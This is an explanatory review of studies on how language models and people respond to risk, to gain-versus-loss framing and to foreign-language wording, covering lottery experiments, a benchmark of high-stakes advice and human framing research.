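In Ge and colleagues' experiment, most models chose more like the payoff maximizer when they had to explain their choice in one sentence. Requiring a mathematical explanation often left them further from the payoff maximizer than requiring a single sentence did. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the payoff maximizer with either kind of explanation.

The reasoning models differed more from one another. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and two of the open models barely changed their choices, Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like the conversational models, and two other open models changed their choices only when asked for mathematics. Ge and colleagues suggest that a conversational model asked for mathematics may produce a longer answer without reasoning any better.

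Ge and colleagues prompted the models for "A" or "B" plus an explanation. If a model writes the letter first, the explanation can't improve its choice. They did not test whether the order of answer and explanation affects the choice.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that four small models generally chose more predictably when they explained their reasoning before answering, but the effect on their risk aversion was mixed. The models still tended to favour an option because of its position, and in most of them this tendency grew.

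### Does mathematical training make the difference?

Open models offer a way to look for the cause of the split, because their developers often release a conversational and a reasoning version of the same model. The table gives the fitted β for gains and losses in three such pairs:

| Model | Odds stated | Past outcomes listed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 / 403 | 7 / 0.82 |
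| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 56 / 0.01 | 17 / 2.84 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 726 / 1,000 | 668 / 585 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 215 / 121 | 4.80 / 1.29 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 |

When the question stated the odds, the version trained for reasoning was far more decisive in every pair and chose more like the payoff maximizer. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups. Versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think saved during training suggest that the difference arises early. The model already behaved like a reasoning model after its first stage, in which it learned to imitate example answers, and the later stages had no systematic effect.

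This evidence has some gaps. Qwen2.5-Math lost most of its decisiveness when it had to work from past outcomes, so mathematical training did not give it a general ability to choose between lotteries. The Olmo comparison also does not cleanly isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the conversational version had received some too. The developers started its first training stage from the reasoning version, which had already finished its own first stage. The conversational version then became less decisive after further training.

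Reasoning models also write out more working before they answer, so the cause could be the working rather than the training. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) that models met basic requirements of rational choice more often when they generated a thinking step. With thinking on, a small Qwen3 model switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payoff became higher.

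But the working can't be the whole explanation, because newer models approach risk neutrality without a separate thinking step. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered OpenAI models a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They varied the sure amount to estimate the point at which each model was indifferent. This was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts as risk-neutral in their test.

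Claude Opus 5 is an exception to this trend among recent models. It was more risk-averse than the other leading models and more sensitive to context and to small changes in the prompt. The division into two groups may therefore fit the models of 2025 better than those of late 2026.

### The same odds in different stories

In each of Ge and colleagues' lotteries, one option has a higher average payoff, so a model can answer every question by calculating. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave every option the same average payoff, so calculating the averages could not decide the choice. One option was a certain gain of 0.5 points, another was a 50% chance of gaining 1 point, and the riskiest was a 25% chance of gaining 2 points.

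Payne put these options into six stories. In one, the coach in a championship game could control the tempo, attack, or launch an all-out "blitz". The others concerned a business merger, a career change, a naval crisis, a border dispute and a blocked trade route. Each story had a gain frame about an opportunity and a loss frame about a threat. Payne also translated the border dispute story into French.

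Five models answered each version 25 times: GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without thinking. Payne scored the safe option as 0, the middle one as 1 and the riskiest as 2. The table shows the average score in the loss frame minus the average in the gain frame, so a positive number means more risk-taking in the loss frame.

| Story | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | o3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
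|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.80 | +1.68 | +1.64 | +1.84 | +1.40 |
| Border dispute | +0.64 | +0.56 | +0.27 | +0.43 | +0.24 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.40 | +0.45 | +0.13 | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Naval crisis | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.28 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Trade route | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.08 | −0.36 |
| Business merger | +0.08 | −0.24 | +0.08 | −0.20 | +0.12 |
| Career change | −0.56 | −0.60 | −0.48 | −0.37 | −0.52 |

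Choices depended more on the story than on the model. In the championship story, the models chose the blitz in 86% of loss-frame runs and 1% of gain-frame runs. In the career story, they took the safe job in 87% of loss-frame runs and 42% of gain-frame runs, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts.

Reasoning made no systematic difference. Claude Sonnet 4 had similar results with and without thinking in every story except the merger. According to Payne, o3 calculated the average payoffs in about 85% of its answers to the military stories, yet it still took more risk in the loss frame. It found that the options were equal, so it had to choose between them on some other basis, and it used the story.

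*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) gives more evidence that reasoning does not always help. Kraishan tested reasoning models and comparable models without reasoning on 30 management problems, five of them about framing. Two of the comparisons, for GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, used the same model with thinking on and off. Across all 30 problems, the reasoning models were no less biased than the others. In the framing problems, the answers of all seven models moved in the opposite direction to people's, by about a third of the answer scale on average.

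*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) instead reports that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were less affected by framing than conversational models of similar size. Five framing problems are too few to settle the disagreement, but reasoning could plausibly help most when a calculation can determine the choice, as it can in Ge and colleagues' lotteries.

### Is the wording the cause?

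Payne concludes that models learn attitudes to risk from the language people use about different subjects, and so are cautious about careers and bold about sport. The results fit this idea, but the two frames of a story often describe different situations. The championship game is tied in the gain frame, while in the loss frame the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. That gives a coach good reason to try something desperate, and GPT-4o gave this reason when it chose the blitz. The loss frame of the career story mentions widespread layoffs, which make a guaranteed job more attractive. Neither pair of frames cleanly tests description invariance.

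The border dispute in French isolates the effect of language better, since only the language changed. In the loss frame, the models chose to negotiate, the safe option, about 25% of the time in both languages. In the gain frame, they did so in 68% of English answers but 40% of French ones. The gap between frames was therefore about 42 points in English and 15 in French. This is one translation of one story, so the difference may come from particular phrases rather than from French in general.

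Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the options in mathematical notation, without a story. The starting point was below zero in the loss frame and at zero in the gain frame. The framing effect disappeared. When the models could say that the options were equally good, o3 did so in all 200 runs and GPT-4o in 196 of 200. When they had to pick one, both chose the certain option in every valid run.

Payne takes this to show that the effect comes from the language of the stories. However, the mathematical prompt also defined the value of each change as equal to its size (V(Δ) = Δ) and told the model to maximize the expected value. These instructions rule out any attitude to risk, so a model that followed them had to rate the options as equal in both frames. A fairer test would have removed the story but left the value function open. The forced choices are also hard to interpret, because the certain option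 always came first in the list. In an answer that Payne quotes, o3 called the risk-free option the natural way to break a tie, but a habit of picking the first option would give the same totals.

Payne's experiment shows that a model's caution in one story is a poor guide to its caution in another, and the same seems to hold between lotteries and advice. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested 54 models and analysed the 29 that answered competently and consistently enough. They compared these models' lottery choices with the advice they gave on 508 dilemmas that people had written about their own lives. The lottery choices did not predict how risky the advice was, but the models' answers to a questionnaire about risk-taking did.

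Part of the reason may be that models often treated lotteries with prizes of up to $10 as maths problems and chose the higher average payoff. Clearer differences between models appeared only with prizes of $1,000 or more. A reasoning model that handles Ge and colleagues' lotteries perfectly may therefore still give advice that depends on the wording, and Zhang and colleagues found that some reasoning models do.

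## High-stakes advice when the same chance is stated as success or as failure

People who ask a model whether to start a treatment or sign a settlement seldom know what each outcome is worth. Often they have a single figure, worded only one way, such as an 80% success rate rather than a 20% failure rate.

Researchers first tested such advice on medical cases. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, prompted GPT-4 to answer as a clinician and gave it a lung cancer case like the one Tversky and Kahneman describe. It recommended surgery 75% of the time when the figures were survival rates and 12% when they were death rates. Gemini-1.0-Pro did not show the effect, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. The gap for GPT-4 is large, but it comes from one famous problem that was very likely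 in the model's training data.

Li, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Cognitive Biases in Artificial Intelligence*, asked Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek about a decision to take a genetic test. They varied how much of the information was positive (20%, 50% or 80%) and whether the positive or the negative part came first. Both models favoured the test more when more of the information was positive, which Li and colleagues call a framing effect. But a mostly positive description gives different reasons from a mostly negative one, and a good adviser should respond to them. Only the change of order kept the content the same, and it made no significant difference, so this experiment found no violation of description invariance. (In the same study, the order of two reports about self-driving taxis did affect both models.)

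In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems by writing hundreds of new scenarios, each in two versions that differ only in whether they state the chance of success or of failure.

### The scenarios

Zhang and colleagues selected and refined 240 scenarios from 288 drafted by GPT-5, with 60 each on health, finance, education or career, and law or consumer rights. In each one, a person is considering a single serious step, such as quitting a part-time job to study for an exam or putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The prompt states the chance in one of three ways and then asks "What should I do?"

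| Frame | How the prompt states the chance |
|---|---|
| Gain | "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome" |
| Loss | "a 40% chance that it will not lead to a positive financial outcome" |
| Neutral | "The estimated probability of a positive outcome is 60%" |

The neutral version still mentions the good outcome, so the main comparison is between the gain and loss versions. Each of the 240 scenarios appears in all three versions with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success, which makes 2,880 prompts. Two annotators checked that the gain and loss versions differed only in how they stated the chance.

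Seven models answered each prompt in a separate conversation at temperature 0. They answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and rated on a scale from 1 to 5 the risk of the step, their confidence, and how strongly the advice supported a concrete course of action ("actionability").

### How the recommendations changed

Zhang and colleagues counted category changes, and among them direct reversals between "yes" and "no", over every combination of scenario, probability and model. The models gave valid answers under all three frames in 6,644 combinations:

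| Gain frame → loss frame | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4,491 | 67.6% |
| "Uncertain" → "no" | 1,301 | 19.6% |
| "Yes" → "uncertain" | 681 | 10.2% |
| Other changes involving "uncertain" | 129 | 1.9% |
| Direct reversals | 42 | 0.6% |

The recommendation changed in 32.4% of combinations, and 98.1% of those changes were to or from "uncertain". Counting only direct reversals would have made the models look almost perfectly consistent. The smaller changes still matter, because a user who hears "uncertain" may go back to the doctor with more questions, while one who hears "no" may drop the treatment.

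At least 92% of the changes were towards a less favourable answer under the loss frame. The rescue problems showed the opposite effect: the loss frame made the safe option look like a certain loss, and models became more willing to gamble. In the advice questions, the model judges only one option and the loss frame states its chance of failure, which resembles attribute framing. Loss wording therefore does not consistently make models bolder or more cautious.

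The effect on the ratings depended on the chance of success:

| Chance of success | Risk rating, loss minus gain | Confidence rating, loss minus gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.535 | +0.794 |
| 40% | +0.287 | +0.555 |
| 60% | +0.209 | +0.194 |
| 80% | +0.109 | −0.138 |

The difference in risk ratings is roughly proportional to the chance of failure, about 0.5 to 0.7 times that chance at all four levels. This may be because models give the risk of failure full weight when the prompt states it, but less weight when they have to calculate it from the chance of success.

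The models' confidence ratings partly follow the size of the number in the prompt. When the chance of success was 20%, the models were much more confident under the loss frame, which states it as an 80% chance of failure. When the chance of success was 80%, they were slightly more confident under the gain frame, which uses the 80% figure. These ratings are rough evidence, because the prompt did not explain what each point on the scales meant.

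### Differences between the models

| Model | Category change | Direct reversal | Risk rating, loss minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | +0.729 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | +0.282 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | +0.143 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | +0.448 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | +0.069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | +0.195 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | +0.115 |

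GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the seven models, raises the overall figure considerably. The other six changed their recommendation in about 27% of cases on average.

How much a model's risk ratings change between the two frames is a poor predictor of how often its advice changes. GPT-4.1-mini's risk ratings changed three times as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its recommendations changed slightly less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence ratings differed between the frames by 1.57 points on average, more than twice as much as any other model's. The wording seems to have affected how firmly Gemini committed to an answer more than how it rated the risk.

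### Why the same-prompt baseline matters

Some of the 32.4% could be random, since each model answered each prompt only once. Repeated runs give a fairer comparison, with 7.12% disagreement between answers to the same prompt and 34.32% across frames. These runs tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 32 scenarios that Zhang and colleagues had rewritten in a more conversational style.

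A little algebra shows why these are the right two numbers to compare. Suppose that a model gives answer k ("yes", "no" or "uncertain") with probability g_k under the gain frame and l_k under the loss frame. Two gain-frame answers disagree with probability 1 − Σg_k², two loss-frame answers with probability 1 − Σl_k², and one answer from each frame with probability 1 − Σg_k·l_k. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives

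excess disagreement = ½ Σ(g_k − l_k)²

The excess is zero if the wording has no effect on the probabilities, however random the answers are, and positive if it does. In the experiment, it was 27.2 percentage points, which is 34.32% across frames (95% confidence interval 31.45 to 37.09) minus 7.12% for the same prompt (5.56 to 8.68). The two intervals are far apart.

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, found a much smaller effect of wording in a related experiment. They gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked positive or negative questions about them, such as whether a treatment works or does not work for a condition. Another model judged what each answer implied about the evidence. Answers to the positive and negative versions disagreed 28.0% of the time, a rate similar to the result for high-stakes advice, but two answers to the same positive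 question already disagreed 23.8% of the time. The wording therefore added only about 4 points, though the difference is statistically significant. The two studies don't conflict, because the models in this experiment had trial results to consult and ran at their default temperatures.

The direction of the changes in the main experiment is further evidence that random variation does not explain them. Random variation should change "uncertain" to "no" about as often as "no" to "uncertain", but 1,301 answers changed from "uncertain" to "no" and at most 129 changed from "no" to "uncertain".

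The repeated runs have limits, and a single model's rate on one set of prompts is a shaky basis for ranking it against others. Pooled over the three models, the conversational rewrite made little difference, with 34.2% of recommendations changing compared with 36.8% for the original wording of the same scenarios. But Gemini 2.5 Pro changed only 14.1% of its recommendations in the conversational version, compared with 32.6% on the full benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 32.0%, compared with 22.8% on the full benchmark. Some of these differences may be due to the choice of scenarios.

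### What human readers noticed

Zhang and colleagues also had three people with computer-science backgrounds read 140 pairs of answers, without knowing the model, the frame or the model's self-rating. On a scale of 1 to 5, the readers judged that answers to the loss frame presented the step as riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and guided the user more directly (3.55 against 3.23). The second difference makes sense, because "no" is more direct than "uncertain". The answers sounded about equally certain under both frames.

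The readers' judgements of risk agreed fairly well with the models' own ratings (correlation 0.70), but their judgements of how certain an answer sounded agreed less well with the models' ratings of their own confidence (0.41). A user who reads the advice may therefore notice the extra emphasis on risk but not the change in the model's stated confidence. The readers sometimes disagreed with one another, especially about certainty, so these averages are more trustworthy than the judgement of any single pair.

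### Why reasoning models changed their advice

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both changed about a third of their recommendations when the same chance was stated as failure instead of success. Ge and colleagues, however, found that reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were stable when lotteries changed from gains to losses. The results differ partly because the lottery study measured reflection (how choices change when gains become losses) rather than description invariance (whether choices stay the same when only the wording changes), but other differences between the tasks matter more.

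A lottery question gives every payoff, so a model that reasons well can calculate which option is better on average. The startup question doesn't give enough information for this. If failure would cost the user the whole $8,000 and success would bring a profit of G, an investment with a 60% chance of success makes money on average only if 0.6 × G is more than 0.4 × $8,000, or G is above about $5,300. With a 20% chance, G must be above $32,000. The prompt doesn't give G, and "not a positive outcome" could mean anything from breaking even to losing everything. It also leaves out how badly the user needs the savings, which the model would need to know to estimate the user's utility function. A model can work out that a 40% chance of failure is a 60% chance of success, but it can't work out these missing facts, so it has to decide on some other basis, as o3 did in Payne's stories.

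The "uncertain" option also affects how often answers reverse, because it creates two thresholds instead of one. Suppose a model's inclination to recommend a step runs from 0 to 1, and it answers "no" below 0.4, "yes" above 0.6 and "uncertain" in between. If loss wording lowers its inclination from 0.43 to 0.37, the answer changes from "uncertain" to "no". If the model had to answer yes or no, with a threshold at 0.5, it would have answered "no" both times. A fall from 0.53 to 0.47 would cause a direct reversal from "yes" to "no" in the forced choice, but the answer would stay "uncertain" with three options. The low rate of direct reversals therefore doesn't show that these models would be consistent if they had to answer yes or no.

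Some of GPT-5's changes may also be random. Users cannot set its temperature, so its answers may have varied more from run to run than those of the other models. Zhang and colleagues ran some models repeatedly, but not GPT-5. Testing it repeatedly with stated payoffs and no "uncertain" option would show which of these explanations matters most.

### Two ways to reduce the effect

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies on the 32 conversational scenarios. The first, probability canonicalization, rewrites the stated chance before the model answers. Both "a 60% chance that it will" and "a 40% chance that it will not" become the same sentence, which gives a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome. The second keeps the user's wording and puts an instruction before it that tells the model to identify both probabilities and then base its advice on them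 and the facts of the scenario, whether the phrasing is positive or negative.

| Prompt | Category change | Direct reversal | Risk rating, loss minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational, no remedy | 34.2% | 0.52% | +0.363 |
| With the instruction | 22.8% | 1.56% | +0.154 |
| With canonicalization | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.010 |

Canonicalization brought the rate down to the level of same-prompt disagreement because it gives both versions the same sentence about the chance, so the experiment in effect runs one prompt twice. The 6.7% is what random variation alone would produce. Canonicalization does not make the model any less sensitive to wording.

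That can still be useful, and it needs no retraining. It also adds no new facts, unlike the information cards in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, which often left a large gap. But Zhang and colleagues inserted the new sentence into a prepared slot in each prompt. A working product would have to find the probability in the user's own words, identify which outcome it refers to and restate it correctly. This is easy with "an 80% success rate" but harder with "most people my age are fine", which contains no number.

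The instruction is a more direct test of the model, because the two prompts still differ. It cut the rate by 11 points. If random variation stayed at about 7%, it removed roughly 40% of the disagreement that the wording had caused. The answer format may have limited the instruction's effect. Under the instruction, the model should identify the probabilities before giving advice, but the required format puts the recommendation first and the reasoning last. A model without a separate thinking step could not write down the probabilities before making its recommendation. The instruction might work better if the explanation came first.

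Direct reversals rose from 0.52% to 1.56% with the instruction, but that is only a change from 6 to about 18 of 1,152 pairs. Zhang and colleagues do not treat it as a reliable increase.

### Consistent advice can still be wrong

The results from Zhang and colleagues cannot show whether canonicalization made the advice better. Most of the scenarios leave out the preferences and circumstances on which a right answer would depend, so the researchers had no answer key to compare the recommendations with. A low category change rate is not enough to show that advice is good, because a model that answered "no" to every question would have a rate of zero and still be useless as an adviser.

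The results also don't show which frame led to better advice. When a startup has a 20% chance of success and would take 40% of someone's savings, "no" may well be wiser than "uncertain". If so, the gain frame led to the worse answer, and a remedy that made the model answer "uncertain" every time would make its advice worse.

Research on patients partly supports stating both figures. *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions*, a randomized trial about blood-pressure medication, suggests that either frame alone may lead some people to decisions that conflict with their own values, and that presenting both may help. But stating both figures is not necessarily neutral. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* describes an experiment in which people who saw benefits as both gains and losses responded much like those who saw only losses. Canonicalization always put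 the chance of success first, and the reverse order might have produced different but equally consistent advice.

### Does the wording carry information?

There is a serious argument that a listener should respond to the frame. Sher and McKenzie (2006) distinguish logically equivalent descriptions, where each is true whenever the other is, from information equivalent ones, where a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. On this view, reacting differently to beef labelled "75% lean" and "25% fat" is irrational only if the choice of label carries no information.

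The reasoning is Bayesian. If speakers are more likely to use wording A when condition C holds than when it doesn't, hearing A should raise a listener's estimate of the probability of C. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, describe an experiment in which people rolled a die six times and reported how often each colour came up. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of those with mostly white dice described the result in terms of black, compared with 36% of those with mostly black dice. People tended to name the colour that had come up more often than expected.

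Suppose a listener knows only that the two kinds of die are equally likely. If the speaker says "black three times out of six", the probability that the die is mostly white is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If the speaker says "white three times out of six", it is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. The reports are logically equivalent, but a listener should draw different conclusions from them.

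Speakers also reveal their opinions in this way. In another experiment, people describing a research team to a supervisor were much more likely to report its success rate, rather than its failure rate, if they had read that the team was impressive, even though the rates were the same. Sher and McKenzie call this an implicit recommendation. They consider the evidence strong for descriptions of a single feature. For problems like the disease problem, they write "we do not know", although people who preferred the safe option described it in terms of lives saved more often than people who preferred the gamble (81% against 48%).

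This objection applies better to Zhang and colleagues' prompts than to the rescue problems. Each prompt describes one feature of one action, and the user is the one who has to decide. Someone who writes that an investment has "a 40% chance" of not working out may be having doubts. Since the prompt contains no other information about the user's preferences, a human adviser might reasonably treat the wording as a sign of doubt and lean towards "no".

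Two results suggest that the models did not change their advice mainly because they were deliberately reading a hint into the wording. The first is the effect of the instruction not to rely on positive or negative phrasing. A model that was reading the wording this way should have stopped when given the instruction, but recommendations still changed in 22.8% of cases, about three times the rate for identical prompts. The models may have followed the instruction badly, though.

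The second test is the pattern across probabilities. In the simplest version of the theory, speakers always name the outcome that is more frequent than expected. If the true chance of success is p, gain wording implies that the expected chance was between 0 and p, and loss wording implies that it was between p and 1. A listener with no prior idea of what to expect would estimate the expected chance, on average, as p/2 after gain wording and (1 + p)/2 after loss wording. These estimates differ by one half for every value of p. The wording is therefore an equally strong hint at all four probabilities, yet the difference in risk ratings was five times as large at 20% as at 80%. This test is weaker than the first because a listener with some knowledge of typical success rates would infer something different.

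The argument also depends on users choosing the wording rather than copying it. Kerschner, Harlfinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Official Online Cancer Screening Information Materials in Europe*, rated 182 official websites and brochures from 26 countries. Only 6 fully met the standard for presenting outcomes in both gain and loss frames, and another 9 met it in part. Few gave adequate figures for benefits or harms in any form. A patient who copies a number from one of these sources will often find it in only one frame. If a health authority chose that frame to encourage screening, a model that treats it as the patient's preference will be following the authority's recommendation instead.

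## Framing problems in a foreign language, for people and for ChatGPT

People sometimes react less to the wording of a decision problem when they read it in a language they learned at school than when they read it in their native language. Keysar, Hayakawa and An reported this in *The Foreign-Language Effect* (2012). They gave students either a version of the disease problem with 600,000 lives at stake or one in which a government tries to save 600,000 jobs, and randomly assigned each student a language and a frame. The students had learned the foreign language mainly in classrooms, and the researchers excluded anyone who could not translate the key parts of the problem afterwards.

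In the first experiment, 121 American students read about the disease in English or in Japanese. Among those who read it in English, 77% chose the safe option in the gain frame and 47% in the loss frame, a wording gap of 30 points. Among those who read it in Japanese, the frame made no significant difference. Two more experiments had the same outcome:

| Native / foreign language | Problem | Students (native / foreign) | φ, native | φ, foreign |
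|---|---|---|---|---|
| English / Japanese | Disease | 61 / 60 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Korean / English | Jobs | 66 / 78 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| English / French | Jobs | 50 / 53 | 0.33 | −0.08 |

Here φ is the correlation between the frame and the choice. When the two frames have the same number of readers, φ is equal to the wording gap or slightly larger, so a φ of 0.41 means a gap of roughly 40 percentage points.

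Students who barely understood the foreign text and picked at random would also show no framing effect. To test for this, Keysar and colleagues gave the jobs problem in Spanish to 84 native English speakers. In the gain frame, 75% chose the safe option, and in the loss frame 71% did. In a third version, the safe option saved only 1,000 jobs, while the alternative gave a two-in-three chance of saving all the jobs. Only 14% chose the safe option in that version, so the students had evidently read the options.

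### Does the effect disappear or only shrink?

With about 30 readers per frame, each foreign-language result has a margin of error of around 25 points, so none of them rules out a moderate framing effect. Pooling the three experiments in the table gives a gap close to zero, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

In *“Piensa” twice*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2013) repeated the test with 656 students and found that the effect shrank but did not always disappear. The table gives the percentage of safe choices under the gain and loss frames, with the difference between the two in brackets.

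| Problem | Native / foreign language | Native | Foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Spanish / English | 68 / 34 (34) | 67 / 50 (17) |
| Disease | Arabic / Hebrew | 76 / 43 (33) | 73 / 63 (10) |
| Company's money | Spanish / English | 71 / 56 (15) | 67 / 61 (6) |

Over all three groups, the gap was 26 points in the native language and 11 in the foreign one. The difference of 15 points is only about two standard errors from zero. The uncertainty is probably larger than that suggests, because all the Spanish students in a classroom were assigned the same language, so differences between classrooms could be mistaken for an effect of language.

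The share of safe choices rose from 45% to 57% in the loss frame but hardly changed in the gain frame.

However, in two online experiments with nearly 1,000 speakers of English and Spanish, the framing effect in the disease problem was as large in the foreign language as in the native one. These participants were older and more varied than the students in the early studies, and probably used their second language more in daily life. So using a foreign language may reduce the framing effect for classroom learners but not for fluent speakers, or the early studies may have overestimated the reduction.

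### Weaker emotion or slower thought?

Keysar and colleagues think the most important cause is emotional distance. Swear words and reprimands provoke a weaker physical reaction in a foreign language, even in people who understand them perfectly. If a sure loss of 400,000 lives feels less terrible in Japanese, a reader has less reason to gamble on avoiding it.

A rival explanation is that reading a foreign language is slow and effortful, which makes people think more carefully. But the effort could also use up attention and leave people to rely on intuition, in which case a foreign language should strengthen the framing effect.

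To test whether people think more carefully in a foreign language, Costa and colleagues gave students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer and no emotional content. Students did no better on it in a foreign language, which counts against a general improvement in reasoning. However, the online experiments cast some doubt on the emotional explanation, because participants rated the second language as less emotional and still showed the full framing effect.

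Pinyin, a spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, offers another way to separate the two explanations. A problem written in pinyin has the same words as in characters, but it is harder to read because adults seldom use pinyin for long texts. If difficulty alone weakened the framing effect, pinyin should weaken it too. *Chinese language bilinguistic system supports the emotional resonance interpretation model* describes an experiment that compared framing in Chinese, English and pinyin, and another that used translation instructions to control how students processed the text. It concludes that emotional resonance was crucial, and that cognitive factors mattered once emotion was held constant. These findings support a mixed explanation more than a purely emotional one.

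### When a foreign language does not help

*Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), a review of the later research, reports that using a foreign language also reduced over-optimism about future events and the tendency to bet more after a win. In a blind auction, the winner is often the person who most overestimated the prize, and so pays too much. BFI's *The Impact of Language on Decision-Making* (2025), a research brief from the University of Chicago, reports that among 357 native Mandarin speakers in Beijing, this "winner's curse" was smaller when people bid in English.

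The effect is often absent from mainly numerical tasks, such as a choice between keeping 20 for certain and a gamble shown as a pie chart. The review suggests that the effect occurs only when a task involves both emotion and a fair amount of text. If so, the plain lotteries that Ge and colleagues gave to language models would be poorly suited to detecting it.

Using a foreign language can worsen moral judgement. People tend to judge queue-jumping, and even murder for selfish motives, less harshly when they read about it in a foreign language. Native Chinese speakers also rated flu and breast cancer as less severe when they read about them in English. Reduced emotion helps only when the emotion was misleading, and it could lead a patient to worry too little about cancer. The review also raises the possibility that mental effort worsens some decision biases, but most of its examples of poorer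 outcomes concern moral judgement rather than framing.

### What is a foreign language for a language model?

In the human experiments, a foreign language is one that a person learned later, in a classroom, and less well. A model doesn't learn one language in childhood and another in a classroom. If it was trained mostly on English text, its other languages resemble foreign languages only in that it was trained on less text in them.

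The resemblance fails on how the language is learned, which matters most for the emotional account. A Korean student learns English largely from textbooks, but a model learns Korean largely from text by native speakers, including about deaths and losses that upset them. If those writers react strongly to loss wording, the model may learn to do the same, even from a small amount of text. "Foreign" could also mean a language the model handles poorly, rather than one with little training text. A model may also process a prompt partly in English whatever language the user writes in, which further blurs the distinction between native and foreign languages.

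In Payne's border dispute, described earlier, the gap between the frames was much smaller in French than in English, which resembles a foreign-language effect. The resemblance is weak evidence of a shared cause, because the choices changed in different frames. The students in Costa and colleagues' experiments changed their choices in the loss frame, while Payne's models changed theirs in the gain frame, where they became less cautious in French.

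A proper test would use both frames in both languages. It would need about 350 runs of each of the four prompts to reliably detect a 15-point difference between the two languages' framing gaps when the choices are fairly evenly split. Testing one model trained mostly on English and another trained mostly on Chinese would help to show whether unfamiliarity or the language itself was responsible. Psychologists have used the same approach with people, comparing Spanish speakers who read English with English speakers who read Spanish.

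### Word associations and GPT-3.5

In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) suggest a different explanation for the human results. Part of the framing effect, in their view, may come from patterns in language, such as the words that usually follow a mention of patients who did not improve. These associations might be stronger in a native language, which would explain why framing has less effect in a foreign one.

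Their evidence is a small test of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It had to say how a hypothetical doctor would rate a medicine on a scale from 1 to 7 after a trial with 100 patients. In the gain frame, 70 patients "showed improvements", and in the loss frame, 30 "did not show any improvements". GPT-3.5 answered 5 all 11 times with the gain frame and 4 all 11 times with the loss frame. American participants' ratings averaged 5.2 and 4.6.

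Random variation is an implausible explanation, because the chance of a perfect split would be less than one in 300,000 if the 22 answers had nothing to do with the frame. Suri and colleagues had also written a new problem, so the model was probably not repeating a textbook answer. But repeated runs of one pair of prompts don't show how often the model would react to other pairs, and Suri and colleagues warn that ChatGPT was very sensitive to small changes in a prompt.

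The test shows that a system trained on text can produce a framing effect without having human emotions when it answers, but it can't rule out that emotions contribute to the effect in people. The training text came from people who have emotions, and a model could learn the choices those emotions led to without having the emotions itself. Suri and colleagues accept this possibility, and also suggest that a model might form its own abstract concepts that lead to similar answers.

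This experiment was entirely in English, so it did not test the part of the conjecture about foreign languages. It also used attribute framing, whereas the human studies that inspired the conjecture used risky choices. The online experiments with English and Spanish speakers fit the conjecture fairly well, since fluent speakers should have strong word associations in both languages, but they also fit other explanations based on fluency.

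### ChatGPT in English, Italian and Spanish

In *Examining Cognitive Biases in ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 through Human Evaluation*, Pantana, Castello and Torre directly compared answers across languages. In March and April 2024, they put three questions to 56 people and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The people answered in their native language and had to give the first answer that came to mind. Each model answered every question 56 times, 27 in Italian, 11 in English and 18 in Spanish, to match the number of native speakers of each language.

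- **Word frequency:** Is "yes" or "no" the more common word? Collections of text in all three languages show that it is "no".
- **Julia's possessions:** Julia walks around in winter in flip-flops, carrying a helmet. Does she own a house on the beach, a house and a motorbike, or a house and a bike? The correct answer is "I don't know".
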